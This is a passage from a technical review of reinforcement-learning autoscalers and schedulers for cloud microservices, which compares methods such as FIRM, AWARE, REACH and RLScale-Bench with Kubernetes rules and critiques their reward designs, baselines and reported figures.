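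These margins are for the whole system, and learning accounts for only part of them. Four of the seven kinds of disturbance were shortages of cache, memory bandwidth, disk bandwidth or network bandwidth, which an autoscaler that monitors only CPU cannot detect directly. FIRM also acts every second, whereas HPA checks every 15 seconds by default. Comparing FIRM with a hand-written rule that has the same measurements, controls and speed would better test what the learned policy adds.

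FIRM can also act too late. Changing a container's resource limits takes 2 to 42 ms on average, but starting a new container takes about 2 seconds. If a latency spike ends before the change takes effect, the change is useless, and Qiu and colleagues warn that a series of late corrections can make the controller oscillate. Adding resources also doesn't help when the cause is a software bug. If a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it, FIRM may keep giving it more.

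### AWARE, which learns across workloads

A policy trained to maximise reward on one workload becomes specialised to it, as Qiu (2024) explains in *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning*. In *AWARE*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by training FIRM's agent on one of 16 cloud workloads and moving it to the others. The agent's reward per episode fell by 45.6% on average. Retraining took about 230 episodes, even though it started from the old policy's weights (transfer learning). Smaller workload shifts reduced the reward less. Larger files lowered it by 12.8%, and switching between busy and quiet traffic, in either direction, lowered it by 20–22%.

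While training from scratch, the agent caused about 56 times as many SLO violations in its first 100 episodes as HPA combined with the Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA), the Kubernetes rule that sets CPU and memory limits from past use. The agent needed about 400 episodes to outperform this combination.

AWARE therefore starts with HPA and VPA in control, whereas the fallback rule in the previous section takes over when queues grow too long. The agent learns from records of HPA and VPA's decisions and takes over when the average reward reaches a threshold. Qiu and colleagues set this threshold at 130, about the reward the two rules obtain. When the threshold was higher, the measured reward never reached it, so the rules stayed in control. When it was lower, the agent took over too early and performed worse.

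AWARE uses meta-learning across many services to adapt quickly to a new workload. A second neural network, the meta-learner, reads 20 past episodes from the workload and condenses them into an embedding, a short list of numbers that the policy receives as an extra input. It uses the episodes with the highest rewards, because those produced by a poor policy reveal little about the workload. Two services that slow down sharply when CPU is short get similar embeddings, so the policy can treat a new service much like a familiar one. Decima similarly benefited from an extra input, the current spacing between jobs, but researchers chose that input by hand, while AWARE learns what to include.

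A monitor then tracks the agent's recent rewards and restarts training if their average drops too far or they vary too much. Qiu and colleagues set the permitted drop at 5 points, or 2.6% of the reward. A smaller value caused constant retraining, and a much larger one made the agent behave as if it had no monitor.

The evaluation of AWARE used 1,000 applications assembled at random from the 16 workloads, 800 to train the meta-learner and 200 to test it. Each main result uses a different baseline.

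| Result for AWARE | Comparator |
|---|---|
| Adapted to a new workload 5.5 times faster | The agent with transfer learning |
| Reward 3.6% lower while serving changing workloads | An agent already fully trained for the conditions |
| 16.9 times fewer SLO violations during training | The agent without HPA and VPA at the start |

The last figure is large mainly because the baseline is so poor. An agent that learns by trial and error on a live service causes many times more violations than the standard rules, HPA and VPA, and AWARE avoids most of these violations by leaving those rules in control during training. This makes training much safer, but an operator who kept HPA and VPA would have avoided the same violations.

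The meta-learning result is stronger evidence for learning because both agents had prior training. AWARE also adapted 4.6 times faster than an agent with transfer learning and hand-picked extra inputs, including a load forecast. But the 200 test applications were new combinations of the same 16 parts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a workload unlike those in training would still require retraining, during which HPA and VPA could take over again. Training the meta-learner took about 312 hours, so the method best suits operators with many similar services.

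AWARE assigns one agent to each application. When several agents share machines, each changes the conditions in which the others learn, for example by taking memory that another needs. Qiu's dissertation addresses this with a separate method that coordinates the agents and gives them a common reward.

### REACH and the price of a move

*REACH* moves services between machines instead of changing their resource limits. Its testbed has two cloud machines and four smaller edge machines close to the users. Services run 1.5 to 2 times as fast in the cloud, but a message between cloud and edge takes about 50 ms. Moving a service to the cloud can therefore slow the application if the services it calls remain at the edge. At each step, the agent either moves one replica or does nothing, and doing nothing ends the episode.

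The reward for a move is the latency before it minus the latency after it, minus a fixed penalty. (The formula has a plus sign before the penalty, but the paper's worked example subtracts it.) In that example, the penalty is 5 and two moves reduce latency from 100 ms to 90 ms and then to 70 ms. The rewards are 100 − 90 − 5 = 5 and 90 − 70 − 5 = 15. They add up to 20, which is the 30 ms saved overall minus 5 for each move, because the intermediate latency of 90 ms cancels out. Apart from a slight discount on later rewards, the agent therefore learns to maximise the total latency saved minus a fixed penalty, in milliseconds, for each move.

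Latencies in the experiments ranged from 100 to 600 ms. The researchers set the penalty at 2, so a move was worthwhile if it saved more than 2 ms. They found that too large a penalty could make the agent choose to do nothing before it had explored enough in training.

For example, suppose that one in four moves saves 40 ms and the other three each add 10 ms. An untrained agent that moves at random saves 2.5 ms per move on average. With a penalty of 2, it gains 0.5 points per move, which is more than the zero it gets for doing nothing, so it keeps moving and can learn which moves are good. With a penalty of 20, it loses 17.5 points per move and soon learns to do nothing. A trained agent that picked only the good moves would still gain 20 points per move. But doing nothing ends the episode, so the agent gets little further practice and may never discover this.

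The problem is the relative scale of the reward's two terms. If the designer measured latency in seconds, it would range from 0.1 to 0.6, and a penalty of 2 would exceed any possible reduction in latency, so the best policy would be never to move anything. The problem would be milder in an application with latencies of 10 to 60 ms, where a 2 ms penalty would rule out many moves that were worthwhile relative to the application's latency. Too small a penalty hardly discourages churn.

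An operator could instead base the penalty on the latency that a move adds. REACH starts the new replica before stopping the old one, but latency still rises briefly, typically for less than a second, while traffic switches over. Suppose requests take 200 ms longer for one second. If the new placement lasts 100 seconds, it has to save 2 ms per request to make up for this. If it lasts an hour, it has to save only about 0.06 ms per request. A fixed penalty is right for only one of these cases, and how long a placement will last is unknown when the agent chooses it.

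After two of the six machines failed, REACH made four moves and had a mean latency of 220 ms on an application whose four services call one another in a chain. This was 19% lower than with Kubernetes' default scheduler and 7.9% lower than with RSDQL, another reinforcement-learning method, which the researchers had adapted to move running services. In a separate test with a traffic surge, REACH made two moves, and its mean latency was 23% lower than the default scheduler's but only 4.7% lower than RSDQL's.

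The rule-based controllers in these tests could choose a machine for a new or restarted replica but could not move a running one, so much of REACH's advantage over them may come from being able to move services. A simple rule that moves running replicas, such as making the single move that most reduces latency in the simulator, would have been a useful additional baseline.

### Rewards for placement in two 2026 schedulers

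Two schedulers from September 2026 place new microservices on machines, and their rewards have similar problems of scale. *MCRL2* bases its reward on how evenly load is balanced between machines. The agent receives 2 points for choosing a machine with below-average load, a penalty equal to the excess for choosing one above average, and −1 if the service doesn't fit. If load is a fraction of capacity and the average is 50%, choosing a machine at 49% brings 2 points, while choosing one at 51% brings a penalty of only 0.01. An empty machine also brings 2 points, so the immediate reward doesn't favour it over the one at 49%.

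The reward includes neither latency nor the call graph. So if the loads are the same, placing two services that constantly call each other on distant machines gets the same reward as placing them side by side.

*DQN-Scheduler* (Alelyani, Data and Mubasher, 2026) includes more goals. It first computes a Pareto front, the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. The reward depends on how far a placement's effects on CPU use, memory use and network traffic are from that set, with penalties for breaking service agreements or adding latency. The three effects need a common scale. If CPU and memory use each change by 0.1 while traffic changes by 50 MB/s, the distance depends almost entirely on traffic unless the designer rescales the values. The latency estimate adds a fixed 175 ms, the delay between data centres in Silicon Valley and Hangzhou, for each link between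 services in different zones, but it does not include time spent queueing at an overloaded service.

The researchers trained MCRL2 on 2,000 service instances from a 12-hour Alibaba trace and tested it on the next 2,000 and the next 4,000 from the same trace, in a simulated cluster of 15 machines. It successfully placed 99.5% and 98.8% of them, over 5% more than the best comparator in each test. The simulator draws running times from a distribution with a mean of 600 seconds, so the tests do not show whether better balance would make real services respond faster.

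Even within one trace, training rewards predicted test results poorly. An agent with a standard network and the same learning method as MCRL2, soft actor-critic, improved about as fast as MCRL2 early in training but levelled off at a lower reward. In the second half of the longer test, it balanced the load worst of all the methods. The researchers attribute this partly to overfitting, meaning that the agent had learned details of the training data that did not hold later in the trace.

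## A container autoscaler with a weighted cost as its reward

REACH's fixed penalty per move can be so large that the agent never moves anything. *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019) describes an autoscaler with the opposite problem, because its agent receives almost no penalty for a change. The agent controls both the number of containers an application has and the size of each one. Rossi et al. tested it in simulation and on a prototype that extends Docker Swarm, a tool for running containers across several machines.

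### Learning with a table

Rossi (2018) describes an early version of this autoscaler in *Autonomic Container Elasticity through Reinforcement Learning*. The state consists of the number of containers (at most ten), their CPU use, and the share of a CPU that each one may use. The last two are rounded to steps of 10%, so there are only about 1,000 states. The agent can add or remove a container, raise or lower the CPU share, or do nothing. A second version has nine actions, so it can change the number of containers and the CPU share at the same time.

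With so few states, the agent needs no neural network. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s. The simplest of the three learning methods that Rossi and colleagues tried, Q-learning, updates one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [c + γ min Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is the cost of the step, s′ is the next state, and the minimum is over the actions available in s′. In a later paper, *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment* (2021), Rossi sets the learning rate α to 0.1 and the discount γ to 0.99. If an entry is 10, the cost of the step is 0.5, and the lowest entry for the next state is 8, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.42, and the entry moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 9.84. The agent usually picks the action with the lowest entry, occasionally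 tries another, and keeps learning for as long as it runs.

Q-learning is slow because each step updates a single table entry. The model-based method learns faster by estimating how likely each next state is and using those estimates to update the table. In the 2018 simulations, Q-learning missed a 50 ms response-time target 19–28% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the model-based agent. Q-learning reconfigured the application 77–90% of the time, and the model-based agent still did so 34–47% of the time.

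Plain Q-learning still lagged in *ARGOS* (2026), which compares controllers that adjust the quality of an analytics service to the available resources. Q-learning did no better than a fixed middle setting and worse than a threshold rule. Agents with neural networks beat the threshold rule by a wide margin when resources stayed scarce.

### The weights

Khilji and colleagues give the weights of the 2019 autoscaler as 0.90 for meeting the response-time target, 0.09 for resources and 0.01 for reconfiguration. If each term lies between 0 and 1, the cost of a step is

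c = 0.90 V + 0.09 R + 0.01 C,

where V is 1 if the application misses its target, R is the fraction of the maximum resources it holds, and C is 1 if the agent has made a change that counts as a reconfiguration. One missed target costs as much as 90 reconfigurations. With the weights in Rossi's 2018 version (0.98, 0.019 and 0.001), it cost as much as 980.

Rossi included the reconfiguration term because resizing a container makes the application temporarily unavailable. Resizing can also harm other programs. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the main autoscaler for Google's internal cloud, explains that a task whose limits rise may no longer fit on its machine. The machine then stops lower-priority tasks, which restart elsewhere and may displace others in turn.

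Autopilot, which in 2020 managed jobs that accounted for over 48% of Google's resource use, also uses a weighted cost with a penalty for changing a limit. One of its two main algorithms uses this cost only to choose among many variants of a simple rule, which sets limits from a moving window of past use. A badly chosen weight would therefore make it choose a less suitable variant, whereas Rossi and colleagues' agent could learn any policy that fits in its table.

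The effect of a weight is hard to predict. In the 2021 paper, Rossi left out the reconfiguration term and varied the weights on performance and resources. With all the weight on performance, an agent with a neural network used 6.6 replicas on average and missed a 15 ms target 1% of the time. With equal weights, it used 3.6 replicas and missed the target 39% of the time. The table-based agent used more replicas with equal weights (5.1) than with all the weight on performance (4.2). It was still exploring when the experiment ended, and it rescaled the application continually.

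### What the total cost hides

Khilji and colleagues re-ran the 2019 autoscaler on 30 windows of its original workload and compared it with a threshold rule that comes with the simulator. With accurate, up-to-date readings, the agent made about 1,500 reconfigurations per window and the rule made 56. Each reconfiguration adds 0.01 to the weighted cost, so the agent's extra ones add only about 14 units per window, the same as 16 missed targets.

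An example shows how much a total can hide. Three controllers each run a service for 1,000 one-minute steps.

| Controller | Missed targets | Average share of resources held | Reconfigurations | Total cost | Total with reconfigurations at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 50% | 10 | 9 + 45 + 0.1 = 54.1 | 57 |
| Restless | 0 | 50% | 910 | 0 + 45 + 9.1 = 54.1 | 318 |
| Lean | 50 | 10% | 10 | 45 + 9 + 0.1 = 54.1 | 57 |

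All three controllers score the same under the published weights. But if each reconfiguration interrupts the service for two seconds, the steady controller causes 20 seconds of interruptions and the restless one causes 30 minutes. The simulated response times might not include these interruptions, so the restless controller could still meet its target every time. Raising the reconfiguration weight to 0.30 gives the restless controller a worse score than the other two. The steady and lean controllers still tie, although the lean one misses its target five times as often while holding a fifth of the resources.

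Khilji and colleagues made the same change to the autoscaler's cost. Setting the reconfiguration weight to 0.30 increased the threshold rule's lead over the agent from 99 to 487 units, but no weight they tried changed which controller won in any of their tests.

Their paper gives the rule's original lead as 99 units in this passage but as 85.8 in its main results, and does not explain the difference. The two figures may reflect different ways of counting reconfigurations. The lead grows from 99 units at a weight of 0.01 to 487 at 0.30, which implies about 1,340 extra reconfigurations per window and a lead of 85.6 at a weight of zero. Since 85.8 is so close to 85.6, the main results seem to use a cost that leaves out nearly all of the extra reconfigurations. Rossi justified the reconfiguration term by the interruptions that resizing causes, so the published cost may penalise changes in the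 size of containers but not in their number. If so, most reconfigurations carried no penalty, and the agent had no direct incentive to avoid them.

### Ten seconds of observation lag

The threshold rule had a lower weighted cost than the agent when readings were up to date, but it failed badly when they were ten seconds old. Khilji and colleagues then replaced the rule with a controller built to HPA's specification, with a target of 50% CPU use. In the table, a positive number means the agent had the lower weighted cost.

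| Condition | Agent's lead over the bundled threshold rule | Agent's lead over the HPA-equivalent controller |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Readings 10 seconds old | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| More very long requests | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Readings tampered with | −91.0 | −36.8 |

In the lag test, the agent's advantage over the HPA-equivalent controller was about 42 times smaller than its advantage over the bundled rule. Comparing the agent only with the bundled rule would therefore exaggerate how much better learning copes with stale readings. In the other three conditions, the agent lost to the HPA-equivalent controller.

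The bundled rule fails under lag because it keeps reacting to a problem it has already solved. Suppose a rule checks CPU use every second, adding a container if it is above 70% and removing one if it is below 50%. The service has four containers and enough traffic to keep three fully busy, so CPU use is 75%. A fifth container would bring it down to 60%. But if readings are ten seconds old, the rule still gets a reading of 75% after adding the fifth, so it adds another every second until it reaches the limit of ten and CPU use is 30%. Once the low readings arrive, the rule removes a container every second and overshoots again, leaving one container with three times the traffic it can handle. In Khilji and colleagues' test, the bundled rule swung between its limits in the same way, and load repeatedly reached about three times capacity. The rule remained competitive with lags of up to two seconds,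 and its problems began at five.

HPA avoids this by tolerating small deviations and waiting five minutes before removing replicas. The timing of its checks probably helps as well. In the example, HPA uses its formula to request six containers at once and doesn't check again until 15 seconds later, when even a ten-second-old reading reflects the change. This would explain why the controller did not collapse even when Khilji and colleagues removed the five-minute wait.

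These features raise the weighted cost when readings are fresh. In each of the three conditions without lag, the HPA-equivalent controller's cost was about 54 units higher than the bundled rule's, perhaps because the controller held spare replicas for longer. Under lag, its cost was 942 units lower. An operator who expects stale readings even occasionally would probably accept the increase.

The agent's remaining 23-unit lead depends on how cautiously HPA is set. Khilji and colleagues tried four CPU targets, each with and without the five-minute wait. Under lag, the agent's lead was largest, at 62 units, with a 40% target and the wait. With a target of 60% or more, HPA beat the agent even under lag, so an operator could have matched or beaten the agent by changing that one setting.

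The agent's result under lag also depends on continued learning. When Khilji and colleagues froze the table after training, the agent went from beating the bundled rule by 965 units under lag to losing to it by 234. Even with fresh readings, freezing raised the agent's cost from 204 to 609. Their main results use the version that keeps learning, because the published autoscaler works that way. But an operator who froze the policy to stop it from experimenting on live traffic would get the version that lost to the bundled rule under lag.

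### Limits in place of weights

Khilji and colleagues argue that an SLO is a condition the system must meet, and that making it one term in a weighted sum is a "category error". The alternative is to minimise one quantity subject to limits on the others. Sachidananda and Sivaraman (2024) scale microservices this way, minimising the dollar cost subject to a latency target. For Rossi and colleagues' autoscaler, an operator could ask for the fewest resources that keep missed targets below 1% of steps and reconfigurations below ten an hour. An operator can judge such limits more easily than a weight of 0.01.

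A common way to train an agent under such a limit is to adjust the penalty automatically. After each batch of experience, the training program updates the penalty λ for a missed target:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (v − v_max)),

where v is the measured rate of misses, v_max is the limit and η sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it is within it, so nobody has to choose the weight in advance.

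Raising penalties to enforce limits on late tasks fails if the limits are impossible to meet. Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026), in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum*, studied agents that decide whether a device's task runs on a nearby server or in a distant cloud. Their simulated systems are small enough to compute the best policy exactly. In one, the operator considers a late critical task five times as costly as a late analytics task. Golla and colleagues rebuilt a published design that raises the penalty for each class of task while more than 5% of its tasks are late. They calculated that under any policy, a weighted average of the two late rates (0.62 for critical tasks, 0.38 for analytics) is at least 5.9%, so the two rates cannot both be 5% or less. Both penalties kept rising, and the agent ended up treating a late critical task as only 1.5 to 2 times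 as costly as a late analytics task. Its cost was 38–58% above the optimum, compared with 11% for an agent with fixed penalties.

A constrained agent did no better than one with fixed penalties when its limits could be met. Golla and colleagues took those limits from the exact optimum, which the operator of a real service would not know. Limits that are reachable on a normal day can also become impossible in an overload, so the operator still has to decide which one to relax first. A limit on an average also allows long failures, since a service that may miss its target 1% of the time can be down for seven hours in a month.

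The same study shows that a weighted sum can work well if its weights match the operator's priorities, but that a mismatch is easy to introduce. Suppose an agent receives 1 point for each task on time and a penalty of 10 or 2 for a late one. The difference between on time and late is then 11 or 3 points, a ratio of 3.7 instead of the intended 5. In one of the simulated systems, this mistake alone would put even a perfect learner 10.4% above the lowest possible cost. Correcting the penalties for the bonus reduced the gap to 0.13% or less in all four systems.

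A smoothing step between the agent and the cluster can limit churn without changing the reward. *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments* (Kumar, Verma and Buyya, 2026) uses one to restrict how far the allocation can change in a given period. This limit holds whatever the agent has learned, but it also slows the response to a sudden surge. A penalty in the reward does not guarantee a limit. The penalty in *Learning to Remember* grows with the size of each change and is minor for small ones, so an agent can keep adding and removing one replica with little penalty.

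Researchers can report each result separately, whatever reward the agent is trained on. Khilji and colleagues ask for SLO violations, churn, overload peaks and tail latency, so that readers can apply their own weights. There may then be no single winner. *VASIM* (Pavlenko, Saur and colleagues, 2024) presents a Microsoft simulator that reports unused capacity, CPU shortages and the number of scaling changes. It finds the best settings for many weightings and plots them as a Pareto front, from which the operator picks a compromise. Testing 10,000 settings of an existing scaling algorithm took less than an hour. A reinforcement-learning agent would usually need retraining for each new set of weights, so mapping its trade-offs this way would take far longer.

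Operators can also use separate figures to answer questions that a total leaves open. Kumar and colleagues report 2,488 scaling events, 1,246 container restarts, 52% CPU use and an SLA violation rate of 11.8% for their autoscaler. An operator who can tolerate a violation rate of at most 5% could rule out the autoscaler from the last figure alone.

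## Six learning algorithms against the standard Kubernetes scaling rule

As Khilji and colleagues point out, Rossi and colleagues compared their autoscaler only with fixed deployments and other learned controllers. They did not test the threshold rule in their own simulator. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared learned agents with HPA, the standard Kubernetes scaling rule. Their benchmark, RLScale-Bench, trains agents with six reinforcement-learning algorithms under the same conditions and reports cost and SLO violations separately. HPA cost less than every agent that kept violations tolerable. On bursty traffic, four of the algorithms produced agents with far fewer violations than HPA. A fifth, DDPG, produced agents that ran a single replica whatever the traffic.

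### One reward for six algorithms

The simulated service can have between one and ten replicas. Every 15 seconds, the agent observes CPU use, memory use, the request rate, the 95th-percentile latency, the error rate and the current number of replicas. It can then add one or two replicas, remove one or two, or do nothing. The SLO requires a 95th-percentile latency below 500 ms and an error rate below 5%. The reward for each step is

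r = −(0.01 × replicas + 1.0 × V),

where V is 1 if the service violates its SLO in that step and 0 otherwise. One violation therefore costs as much as running 100 replicas for one step, or 100 replica-steps. Dropping from ten replicas to one saves only 0.09 per step. If the traffic needs three replicas, running one saves 0.02 per step, which pays off only if it causes a violation in fewer than one step in 50. The training program rescales the reward to lie between −1 and 0, but this leaves the proportions unchanged.

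Three of the algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, choose directly among the five actions. The other three, SAC, TD3 and DDPG, produce a number between −1 and 1, which a small program converts into one of the five actions. Zhang and colleagues gave all six neural networks of the same size and the same 50,000 training decisions, equal to almost nine days of simulated traffic. They trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the random choices made in training, so a good result from a single seed may be luck.

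The researchers trained every agent on one traffic pattern, a random walk between 30 and 250 requests a minute that the benchmark calls variable. They then stopped the learning and tested each agent on that pattern and five others. Constant traffic stays near 100 requests a minute, periodic traffic rises and falls between 50 and 200 every ten minutes, and ramp traffic climbs steadily from 50 to 250. Bursty traffic spikes at random times, ranging from 50 to 300, and flash traffic jumps from 80 to 240 and back.

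HPA ran with a CPU target of 70%. A controller that picked its actions at random provided a lower bound on performance.

### Lower cost or fewer violations

HPA, PPO and SAC had no violations on constant, periodic or ramp traffic, but their results differed on the other three patterns. The table gives the mean number of violations, and the cost on bursty traffic as a percentage of HPA's.

| Controller | Violations, variable | Violations, bursty | Violations, flash | Cost, bursty |
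|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | 10.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 100% |
| DQN | 31.2 | 17.4 | 32.5 | 116% |
| PPO | 12.6 | 13.7 | 19.1 | 124% |
| SAC | 1.9 | 8.1 | 18.9 | 148% |
| A2C | 12.9 | 12.4 | 23.3 | 152% |
| TD3 | 475.2 | 75.0 | 180.0 | 208% |
| Random | 115.7 | 33.4 | 68.8 | 236% |
| DDPG | 791.9 | 125.0 | 300.0 | 44% |

HPA was the cheapest controller on all six patterns, excluding DDPG and TD3, which had hundreds of violations. The cheapest of the other learning agents cost 12% to 43% more than HPA, depending on the pattern.

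PPO had 54% fewer violations than HPA on bursty traffic, a large difference compared with the spread between PPO's five seeds (5.6 violations). SAC's lead over PPO is less certain, because the gap is also 5.6 violations and SAC's seeds varied by 7.5. On flash traffic, HPA had fewer violations (15.0) than the best agent (18.9, with a spread of 24.6), although Zhang and colleagues say that HPA trails the best agents there too.

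Whether PPO or HPA did better on bursty traffic depends on how violations are weighed against replica time. PPO ran about half a replica more than HPA on average, or roughly 130 extra replica-steps over a 240-step test. It had 16.3 fewer violations, so it used about 8 extra replica-steps, or two minutes of one replica's time, for each violation it avoided. The reward function penalises a violation as much as 100 replica-steps, so PPO's policy was much better by that measure. HPA is the better choice for an operator who wouldn't run a replica for two more minutes to avoid 15 seconds of slow responses.

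Scoring every controller by the training reward gives a more mixed result than scoring by cost alone. In 240-step tests, HPA would come first on periodic, ramp and flash traffic, SAC on variable and bursty traffic, and DDPG on constant traffic. DDPG's result has little to do with good scaling.

### Spare replicas instead of forecasts

HPA handles gradual changes well because its target leaves spare capacity. In the simulator, a replica's CPU use is 5% plus 0.7 percentage points for each request per minute. HPA adds a second replica once the first receives more than 93 requests a minute, but the first replica's CPU isn't full until about 136. If the ramp takes the whole hour, traffic grows by less than one request per minute between checks, so HPA has about 50 checks to react.

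A burst can use up that margin between two checks. Suppose traffic is steady at 80 requests a minute. One replica runs at 61% CPU, below the target, so HPA keeps one. If traffic then jumps to 240, the replica is overloaded until HPA next acts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the agents' advantage on such traffic to proactive scaling, which means adding replicas before a violation occurs. But they generate the bursts with a Poisson process, in which a new burst is equally likely at every moment regardless of when the last one came, so the agents cannot predict one from the six readings. They could only protect the service by holding spare replicas all the time, and their replica counts suggest that they did. SAC averaged 3.19 to 3.78 replicas across the six patterns, PPO 2.68 to 3.18, and HPA 2.0 to 3.0.

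On bursty traffic, the random controller ran more than twice as many replicas as HPA but still had more violations, because it sometimes removed replicas just before they were needed. The agents did learn to avoid running too few replicas.

HPA can also keep spare replicas if the operator lowers its CPU target. With a 50% target, the formula gives two replicas at 80 requests a minute instead of one. When traffic jumps to 240, each replica receives 120, CPU use is 89%, and the simulator's latency formula gives about 155 ms, well within the SLO. A lower target would raise HPA's cost, perhaps to PPO's level or beyond. Zhang and colleagues tested only the 70% target, so their results can't show whether PPO has fewer violations than an HPA that costs the same. That comparison would measure what learning adds beyond lowering the CPU target.

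*HPAQT* describes a method that uses learning to adjust an autoscaler's threshold to meet a high-level goal and leaves the scaling to a simple rule. The method had a tenth as many violations as Q-Threshold, its reference method, and also beat standard HPA. Its violation rate stayed below 0.5% in more than 12 hours of tests.

The choice of comparator strongly affected the results in Zhang's earlier work. *KIS-S* (2025) presents a PPO autoscaler for AI models that run on graphics processors, and reports a 75% gain in reward over controllers that watched only CPU use. A graphics processor can be fully busy while the CPU beside it is nearly idle, so a CPU-only rule may not detect the overload. In RLScale-Bench, CPU use rises in direct proportion to traffic, and a CPU-only rule is much harder to beat.

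The benchmark's HPA is also simpler than the real one. Zhang and colleagues implement the formula and the limits of one and ten replicas, but not the 10% tolerance or the five-minute wait before removing replicas. If bursts came less than five minutes apart, the real HPA would still have the replicas it added for the previous burst, so it would probably have fewer than 30 violations, at a higher cost.

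### How much harm the workload shift did

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO failed to extrapolate from its training traffic to bursts. SAC did better but needed extra replicas to do so, which they call a "transfer tax". They note that HPA has no such tax because it does not train on any workload.

The figures only weakly support this account. PPO had 12.6 violations on the pattern it was trained on and 13.7 on bursty traffic, so it did about equally badly on both. Violations on different patterns are hard to compare, because some patterns are harder than others for any controller. Measuring the harm from a workload shift requires comparing the agent with one trained on the test traffic. Mao and colleagues had such an agent in their tests of Decima, but no agent in RLScale-Bench trained on bursty traffic.

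The results are better evidence against choosing a controller by testing it on only one traffic pattern. HPA had more violations than any of the four workable types of agent on bursty traffic, but fewer than any of them on flash traffic.

### Why DDPG settled on one replica

All five DDPG agents ended up running one replica on every pattern. This works on constant traffic, where a single replica receiving 100 requests a minute runs at 75% CPU and responds in about 130 ms. DDPG averaged 0.9 violations there at half of HPA's cost. Zhang and colleagues' combined score for cost and violations ranks DDPG first of the eight controllers on constant traffic and last on the other five patterns, so an operator who tested only on constant traffic would have chosen it.

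The reward includes the SLO, although Zhang and colleagues take the collapse as a warning against minimising cost without regard to it. Each violation lowers the reward by 1.0, while running one replica raises it by at most 0.09 per step, so the policy scored far worse than HPA or any of the agents that worked on the variable traffic used in training. The fault therefore lies in the training method, and a larger penalty for violations might not have corrected it.

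Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between continuous outputs and whole replicas. Like A2C, DDPG trains an actor and a critic, but its critic predicts the return from using the actor's output in the current state. Training moves that output in the direction that raises the predicted return. This works well when a slightly larger output has a slightly different effect, as with steering angle.

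The conversion to whole replicas removes that gradual effect:

| Actor's output | Action |
|---|---|
| Below −0.6 | Remove two replicas |
| −0.6 to −0.2 | Remove one |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | Do nothing |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Add one |
| Above 0.6 | Add two |

Moving the actor's output from 0.25 to 0.55 doesn't change the number of replicas, but moving it from 0.59 to 0.61 adds one. The true return is therefore flat across outputs that give the same number of replicas, and it jumps where the number changes. As a result, the gradient the actor gets from the critic is either zero or, near a jump, very erratic.

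The problem is worst at the limits. A service with one replica can't remove any, so every output from −1 up to 0.2 leaves it at one. An actor whose output has drifted to −1 would have to raise it by more than half its range before the replica count changed. At ten replicas, the maximum, every output above −0.2 leaves the count at ten, so an agent can get stuck there too.

TD3, a refinement of DDPG, seems to have had three of its five agents stuck at one replica and the other two stuck close to ten. If those two had hardly any violations, TD3 would have about three-fifths as many as DDPG, which is almost exactly what it had on the five patterns with changing traffic. TD3's reported average cost, 4.7 times DDPG's, also fits, since three agents at DDPG's cost and two at ten times that would average 4.6 times.

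SAC's results are the main evidence that continuous outputs alone don't explain the poor performance of DDPG and TD3. SAC used the same conversion, yet it had fewer violations than PPO, A2C and DQN on variable, bursty and flash traffic. Zhang and colleagues' claim that discrete algorithms beat continuous ones by one to two orders of magnitude holds for DDPG and TD3, but not for SAC. However, SAC cost 10–30% more than PPO.

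Exploration probably explains the difference. SAC samples its output at random from a range that it learns, and its training objective rewards randomness, so even an agent at one replica will sometimes produce an output above 0.2 and gain experience of running with another replica. DQN picks a random action at least 5% of the time during training. Two of its five actions add replicas, so it tries adding one or two at least 2% of the time. DDPG and TD3 always use the actor's current output unless the designer adds noise, and the published settings list no exploration noise. Even if the training program added some, a small disturbance around −1 would still leave the service at one replica.

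Short training may also have contributed. The 50,000 decisions amount to about 208 one-hour episodes, while FIRM's agent was no better than Kubernetes' autoscaler for its first 900 episodes. Hamadanian and colleagues' agent needed about 728,000 decisions to learn a single workload. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that undertraining may explain some of the gap and leave longer runs to future work. Training DDPG for longer, with enough noise to cross several bands, would help separate the possible causes.

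Zhang and colleagues recommend PPO or A2C for resources that come in whole units. This is a reasonable default, since an algorithm that assigns a separate probability to "add one replica" can try that action without crossing a flat region. But their results don't justify ruling out every continuous method.

### Figures that do not match the set-up

Several of the published figures don't match the described tests. Each test lasts 240 steps and can have at most one violation per step, but DDPG averaged 989 violations on the ramp. The tests may have been longer than stated, or the count may cover several runs.

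The reported costs are too low by a much larger factor. At $0.01 per replica per step, one replica costs $2.40 over 240 steps, or one hour. DDPG always ran one replica, but its reported cost is $0.0011, about 2,200 times less. Zhang and colleagues describe the $0.01 price as close to a cloud rate of $0.04 per processor-hour, but $2.40 an hour is 60 times that rate.

The dollar amounts are unreliable, but comparisons such as "24% more than HPA" can stand because the relative costs mostly agree with the reported numbers of replicas. For example, HPA held two to three replicas, and its costs are about two to three times DDPG's. The estimate of 8 replica-steps per avoided violation depends on the length of the tests. If the tests lasted 1,000 steps, the estimate would be about 33, still well below the 100 that the reward assigns.

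HPA's results also have a spread of zero on every pattern, including the random ones. Zhang and colleagues say they ran it with five different sets of random noise, which should have produced at least small differences on bursty traffic. The tests probably replayed the same traffic each time. If so, the spreads for the agents reflect differences between trained networks, and the results don't show how much HPA's 30 violations depend on one particular series of bursts.

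The simulator covers one service and calculates latency only from the current traffic per replica, so no backlog carries over from one step to the next. On a real service, a replica that can finish 136 requests a minute but receives 240 a minute would have about 26 waiting after 15 seconds, and these would delay later requests even after new replicas started. Leaving out the backlog helps any controller that reacts late, so the agents' advantage over HPA on bursts could be larger in practice.

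### Two PPO autoscalers with late and incomplete readings

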